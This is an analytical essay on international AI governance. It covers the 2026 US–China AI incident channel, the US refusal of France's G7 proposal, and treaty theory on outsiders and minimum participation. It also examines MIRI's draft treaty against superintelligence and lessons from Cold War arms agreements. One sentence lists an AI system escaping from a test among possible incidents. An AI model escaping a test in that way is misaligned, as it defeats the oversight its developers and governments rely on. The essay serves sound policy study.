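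This would also explain what happened to a French proposal in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. France, which chairs the G7 in 2026, wanted a high-level working group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the Senate that she had held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, without success. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe, says that the United States would not join the other six in a statement and asked them to wait for its own assessment. A White House official called the plan vague and expressed concern about unnecessary bureaucracy.

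France could publish only a summary in its own name on 20 October, but it intended to try again in December. The official may have been right that the plan was vague. But neither Chinese influence nor the UN's mandate can explain this refusal, because China is not in the G7 and the UN had no part in the plan.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

At the time of the G7 refusal, the United States was setting up something similar with China. On 24 September 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two governments had discussed AI during a round of trade talks in the United States. This was their first AI dialogue within those talks, but American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024.

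The agreement came the next day, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The American text uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, but China's text says "AI".

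The Tribune points out that the two governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both governments understood what a nuclear incident was. An AI incident might be a stolen model, an AI-run cyberattack or a system that escapes from a test, and a government would often have reasons to keep any of these secret.

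On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan in more detail. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Six days later the US Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected.

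Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised November session of the dialogue.

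Bessent announced the meeting's most specific result the next day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying the two leaders agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen's (2026) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work. "Major" is also undefined, and an oral promise is easy to reinterpret.

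Even so, the promise is evidence about the earlier refusals. In February both governments declined to endorse the A Coruña text, which affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. By November, if Bessent is right, they had agreed with each other on a similar principle.

Something similar happened in 2024. China did not endorse the Seoul text, which said that humans should keep control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden met in Peru and jointly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control those decisions.

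Neither government seems to have objected much to the principle of human control. They may have preferred to accept it from an equal, in their own words, rather than from a summit that smaller countries organised. But the summit texts also contained many other provisions, while the private understandings were shorter and vaguer. Either power could have objected to one of those provisions, such as the request in A Coruña to share information about oversight.

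Trump's remarks make it hard to predict whether the dialogue will lead to any rules. After the meeting, he claimed that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI, according to Mint, which cited a Fox News report. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The two statements are compatible if he wants rules that only the two countries control, but he may not have settled on a policy.

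### How other countries have responded

Other governments have said little directly about the American–Chinese channel, and the clearest objections come from commentators. An article in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, argues that the channel may reduce misunderstandings between the two countries but does nothing to check anyone's AI systems or include other countries. It also suggests that the two countries' competition for customers gives India some bargaining power. This is not the Indian government's position, and India has reason to be careful because it wants American chips and investment.

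The Brussels Times article is similar in tone and says that Europe is not part of the conversation. It expresses more concern about the two powers' unwillingness to slow down than about what they might impose.

Days before Xi's visit to Washington, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU had already proposed an alternative in "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries represented. The leaders wanted mandatory testing, outside review of companies' safety plans, and reports between governments about serious incidents. They also wanted the UN to consider a body, modeled on the IAEA, that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed. The proposal, which predated the Washington agreement, included an incident-reporting system that more than two countries could use.

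European leaders have reacted more strongly to their dependence on American and Chinese technology than to the talks. At a meeting in Paris in early December 2026, eight large European companies promised to cooperate on AI projects. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said there that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*. President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe had to speed up. The companies plan to build computing capacity and design advanced chips. The plan recalls de Gaulle's response to the test ban, but Macron's government is still trying to persuade the Americans to join a common text.

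No government appears to have denounced the channel the way China denounced the test ban in 1963. Unlike the test ban, an incident line takes nothing away from the countries outside it, and those countries can also set up their own. France did not protest against the Washington–Moscow hotline, and in 1966 it arranged its own direct line to Moscow.

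## Can an AI agreement start without a major power?

A hotline is useful to the two governments that share it, even if every other country stays out. But a country that accepts a limit on training AI models may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. Scholars have studied this problem mostly in environmental treaties, and two well-known lines of work point toward opposite conclusions.

### Two theories about outsiders

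Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observed that international organisations rarely begin with all the members their founders eventually want. They argue that it can be sensible to start with only the countries keenest to cooperate, then admit others in order of keenness.

If everyone negotiates at once, the keen countries have to weaken the rules until the reluctant ones accept them. Starting alone lets the keen countries write strict rules, and each later applicant decides whether to join on those terms. A newcomer then has one vote among members who mostly like the rules as they are. Downs and colleagues conclude that this greatly eases the usual trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them.

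They support the argument with the history of the European Union and data on twenty environmental agreements. The European case fits well. Six countries founded the Common Market in 1957 without Britain, and had written its farm policy by the time Britain joined in 1973. Starting without Britain gave the founders deeper rules, but Britain had to accept the farm policy when it joined and complained about the cost for years.

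But a common market is worth having even if a large neighbour stays out, which is much less true of a limit on weapons. The political scientist Michael Gilligan also argued in 2004 that the trade-off disappears if members can take on different levels of obligation.

The economist Scott Barrett is more pessimistic. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that nobody can force a government to join a treaty or stop it from leaving. If other countries cut their pollution, an outsider gets cleaner air without cutting its own. An agreement therefore lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving.

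A standard version of this model shows how hard that condition is to meet. Each country gains *b* from every unit of pollution that any country cuts, and cutting *a* units costs it *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts *b* units. In a group of *m* countries that consider their joint benefit, each cuts *mb*. If one leaves, it saves most of its costs, but the others each reduce their cuts to (*m* − 1)*b*. Staying is at least as good for a member as leaving only if (*m* − 1)(*m* − 3) ≤ 0, so no group larger than three is stable, even if a hundred countries share the problem.

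The limit of three depends on these particular costs and benefits. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 are not too many for others. Worldwide agreements tend to hold when there is little to gain from them. The Seabed Treaty looks like an example, since more than 90 countries have joined a ban that requires very little of them.

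One remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have joined. Until then, the treaty binds no one, so a country that stays out cannot benefit from the others' restraint. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) describes a laboratory test in which players voted on the minimum and then decided whether to join. The clause worked well when the best agreement needed every player, but when the best agreement needed only some of them, some players sometimes blocked it, apparently because they disliked letting anyone free-ride.

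Governments also bargain over the minimum participation clause. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* shows that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power may negotiate a lower minimum and stay out. A major AI power would have plenty of bargaining power, so it might be able to do this.

Statistical work on environmental treaties is a little more encouraging. Monitoring and enforcement provisions do not seem to deter countries from joining, and countries join more readily when a treaty offers them assistance. But few of those treaties asked a government to give up something it thought essential to its security.

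### A worked example

In an example with made-up numbers, two countries draft an agreement to restrain some activity. Each gains 10 from the other's restraint and loses 30 times *s*, where *s* is the share of the activity carried out by a third country that stays out. Each drafter's net gain is 10 − 30*s*, so they break even when *s* is one third.

| Case | Outsider's share (*s*) | Loss (30*s*) | Net gain for each drafter |
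|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | about 0 | about 0 | about 10 |
| AI, small outsider | 5% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| AI, large outsider | 40% | 12 | −2 |

The United States and the Soviet Union could start the ban on seabed nuclear weapons without France and China because neither country had any there. The drafters of an AI agreement could accept a country staying out if it had 5 per cent of the world's AI capacity, but not if it had 40 per cent.

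An outsider's share can also grow. If it starts at 5 per cent and doubles every year, it passes one third after about two years and nine months. The agreement could still be worth starting, because the drafters would benefit in the meantime, but only if they could leave or change the terms quickly. The agreement might also speed up the outsider's growth, if researchers and investors moved there because it had no limits.

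The right measure for *s* is unclear. France and China accounted for 100 per cent of nuclear tests in the atmosphere after August 1963, yet the superpowers stayed in the test ban because they were still far ahead. The outsiders' ability to threaten the drafters mattered more than their current activity.

The same difficulty arises with China and AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15 per cent. If China's share is 15 per cent, an agreement without it would leave each drafter with a net gain of 5.5. But China's share should be much higher if what matters is how soon it could match the best American models.

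### What published AI treaties propose

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Members would:

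- ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed;
- require approval for runs above 10²² operations;
- keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, at monitored sites;
- restrict research that would make AI more capable or harder to monitor.

The United States and China would have to join first. They would form an Executive Council, which could later add members but would decide only by consensus. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval, on site, for any training run above the lower limit in any member country. Only the Council could amend the agreement. Other member countries could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

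Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression. But the country under attack would not have agreed to this, and if it had nuclear weapons, the threat to attack it would hardly be credible.

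The nearest Cold War precedent is Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev about China's nuclear programme, which failed even though China did not yet have a bomb.

The draft covers leaving in more detail than joining. None of its fifteen articles is specifically about accession or entry into force. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to follow the first two, either for security and access to chips or because of sanctions. A member leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. The test ban required three months' notice and let a departing country keep all its weapons.

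The agreement would have to cover Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member. One proposal is to copy Taiwan's arrangement under the NPT. Other governments do not count Taiwan as a party to that treaty, but Taiwan says it considers itself bound by it and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants.

Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for the full agreement, and describe one way to build up to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then set up secure communication channels and tell each other about large training runs. Other countries could start disclosing information voluntarily at that stage. The two governments would only later test limits on each other and turn them into a treaty. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 resembles one of the early steps, but neither government has accepted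 any limit on training.

An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also calls for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development. It borrows from the NPT, which the superpowers wrote, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which France and China helped negotiate.

MIRI's draft is much closer to the first model. It would give the United States and China more formal power than the co-chairmen ever had in Geneva, and France, Britain and India would have to accept foreign inspectors under rules they could not amend. There is a good reason for this, since a small Council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. But Kuwait complained in 1970 that treaties were becoming a private hunting ground for the great powers, and the same complaint applies to MIRI's draft.

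### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting until every major power is ready is that a partial halt might achieve little. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they thought the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

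Research by outsiders would also weaken the agreement's limits on its own members. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. A member could keep sixteen H100 chips without monitoring, and these would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. After two more years of progress at the same rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in less than three months. The draft bans members from doing the research behind this progress, but an outsider could do it and publish the results.

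The NPT has lasted even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single exception to an AI agreement could be fatal. Someone who thinks AI's dangers are more like those of cyberattacks, which do damage but leave time to recover, has much less reason to insist that every country join.

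There is also a diplomatic argument for waiting. A country that had no part in drafting an agreement may refuse to join it for decades, and by then the countries that drafted it may be unwilling to reopen it.

The main argument for starting without a major power is that waiting for everyone gives each government a veto. If the United States and the Soviet Union had waited for France and China before signing the 1963 test ban, they might have kept testing in the atmosphere into the 1970s and produced far more fallout than the French and Chinese tests did.

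Delay also makes an AI agreement harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and governments have time to build secret data centres. This worries MIRI too, although its draft agreement cannot take effect until both the United States and China agree to it.

### The case for starting

Countries that start early can work out methods that a larger agreement would need. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chips that governments could reliably monitor from a distance. A smaller group could pay for that research, train inspectors and test the methods on its own data centres, even if the absent power does not restrain itself.

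The same is true of sharing test results, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In the worked example, the loss for these measures would be close to zero, whatever the outsider's share. A group of middle-sized countries could therefore start them without the United States or China, though it would learn less about the most advanced models.

One objection, which China also made to the arms treaties, is that easy measures can take the place of harder ones. A group that shares incident reports might lead voters to think someone is controlling AI when nobody is.

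A major power may also obstruct an agreement it refuses to join. France and China could not stop other countries from joining the arms treaties, but the United States may have more influence over an AI agreement because many countries depend on American chips and cloud services. It could penalize them for joining. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that when Trump spoke against "globalist" regulation in Shenzhen, he added that the United States would not allow it.

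According to The Straits Times, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government with that aim is unlikely to join an agreement to limit AI training just because smaller countries have, but it might join if China did.

The case for starting early is strong for testing, reporting and research on monitoring, but weak for a halt to frontier training, which would make little sense without both the United States and China. The strategy that Downs and colleagues propose is little help with a halt, because it works best when the founders can do without the reluctant countries.

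### How far the Cold War comparison holds

France and China joined most of the old treaties 12 to 28 years late, and the parties could usually wait without much harm. AI changes much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the technology, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers.

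The first lag is about joining a treaty and the second is about technical ability, so a fairer comparison is with how long France and China took to catch up on weapons. The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb design in November 1952. China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and France in August 1968, about 15 years later. Even on this comparison, AI developers catch up many times faster.

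In the data behind the estimate, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error are several points wide, so the gap for any single pair of models is uncertain.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about three months in October 2025, and at six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter, gives a range of three to seven months on the same index and notes that simple test set-ups do not show what models can do with better software around them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even a gap of eight months or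 a year would be far shorter than 15 years.

But a short lag shows only how soon a follower can match what a leader has already done. Followers learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped, the followers might catch up in months and then advance more slowly. This makes a pause without one major power somewhat less dangerous than the four-month figure suggests.

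Another difference is that private companies build most of the leading AI models, and they can move staff and computing power between countries. The French state ran its whole nuclear programme, so de Gaulle could decide by himself whether to go on testing. A government that joins an AI agreement has to control its AI companies, which may lobby it not to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to this problem than the nuclear treaties, because it opened private chemical plants to inspectors.

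Model weights, the numbers that training produces, have no counterpart in the nuclear treaties. A country that steals a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, but a copied set of weights can run on any suitable computer. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not stop people from using models already released, and propose only to ban large-scale further training of them. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models that run on a consumer graphics chip matched the most advanced models within a year or less. An AI agreement would therefore have to start before a dangerous model existed, whereas the test ban could still do some good after hundreds of tests.

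Chip supply, by contrast, gives the founders of an AI agreement a way to put pressure on outsiders. A few companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States control steps in chip production that nobody else can easily replace, whereas the superpowers had no such control over uranium.

The nearest parallel is from the mid-1960s, when the United States blocked the export of its most powerful computers for use in French weapons research. France started a national computer programme in 1966 and still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Advanced chips are much harder to make than the computers of the 1960s, so the same policy may work for longer against China. But it also gives China a strong reason to build its own supply, which would end the pressure.

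### Design choices

#### A seat in the drafting

France and China quickly signed the treaties they helped negotiate, but a seat at the talks did far less to bring them into treaties that others had already finished. An absent AI power would therefore need to be involved before the main limits are settled. If it refuses, the drafters could keep a seat open for it, as the Geneva disarmament talks did for France, but they should also ask what it objects to.

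Including a major power in negotiations usually means giving it a veto, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, has achieved little since 1996. Drafters could reduce this problem by giving every major power a say over the text without letting any of them stop the others from starting the agreement.

#### A text that latecomers can change

An amendment article is not much use if the states that drafted the treaty can block every amendment. The test ban let a third of its parties call a conference to change it, but any change needed the consent of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. Other parties convened such a conference in January 1991 to extend the treaty to all nuclear tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and the treaty stayed as it was.

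MIRI's draft has the same weakness for everyone outside the Council. It could be improved by promising a Council seat to any country that joined with more than a stated share of the world's AI computing power. A latecomer would then gain real influence by joining, and the founders would know in advance how many vetoes they might face.

#### Review conferences

Countries outside a treaty seem to be drawn in by a review conference only when it will decide something important. The coming decision on extending the NPT gave France and China a reason to join, while ENMOD's two review conferences gave France no similar reason.

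MIRI's draft provides for a review every three years, compared with every five for the NPT. In the worked example, the outsider's share would pass one third about three months before the first review. The Council could act earlier, and its technical body could immediately tighten some limits for thirty days, but other members would have no regular chance to object before the review. A yearly review would suit AI better, and an agreement that expired unless its members renewed it would give outsiders a reason to attend.

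#### Thresholds for entry into force

Arms treaties have used several kinds of minimum-participation clause, with very different results.

| Treaty | Who had to join before it took effect | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Its three authors | October 1963 |
| NPT, 1968 | Its three depositaries and 40 other countries | March 1970 |
| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | 22 countries, including its three depositaries | May 1972 |
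| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 countries | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named countries | Not in force |

None of the first three treaties needed ratification by France or China to take effect, so neither country could delay them. The 1996 test ban names every country with significant nuclear technology and requires all of them to ratify it. It has still not taken effect because several, including the United States and China, have not done so. Naming a country can also provoke it to oppose the treaty. India said the requirement infringed its sovereignty and blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty had to go to the UN General Assembly.

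The Chemical Weapons Convention did best at drawing in reluctant powers. By October 1996, 65 countries had ratified it, which meant it would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States and China. Countries that had not joined by then would have no say in the first decisions of the new inspection body and would face restrictions on trade in some chemicals. The United States and China both ratified on 25 April.

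This seems a promising model for an AI agreement on testing or monitoring. The founders could set a date, reserve early decisions for members and restrict some chip sales to outsiders. It would not work for a halt to frontier training. A halt would need a clause naming the United States and China, and either might never join.

#### Parallel pledges

A power that will not join an agreement can still promise to follow its rules, as France did with the NPT, and the Nuclear Tests cases showed that a public promise can be legally binding. Such a promise would suit a country that mainly objects to how other governments wrote the agreement, because it could accept the rules without endorsing those governments.

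Trump and Xi's promise on military AI is much weaker than France's. Bessent announced it in a CNBC interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so a court would have far less evidence to rely on than it had in France's repeated public statements.

AI pledges are also harder to check. Australia and New Zealand could detect a French test from its fallout, but nobody can see from abroad whether a human approved a military decision or how long a company trained a model. A useful pledge would need some evidence, such as a list of large data centres or visits by inspectors. Taiwan's arrangement with the nuclear inspectors shows that a government can offer such evidence without being a party to a treaty. The United States and China would find this harder, because each would be opening its most valuable technology to people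 it suspects of spying.
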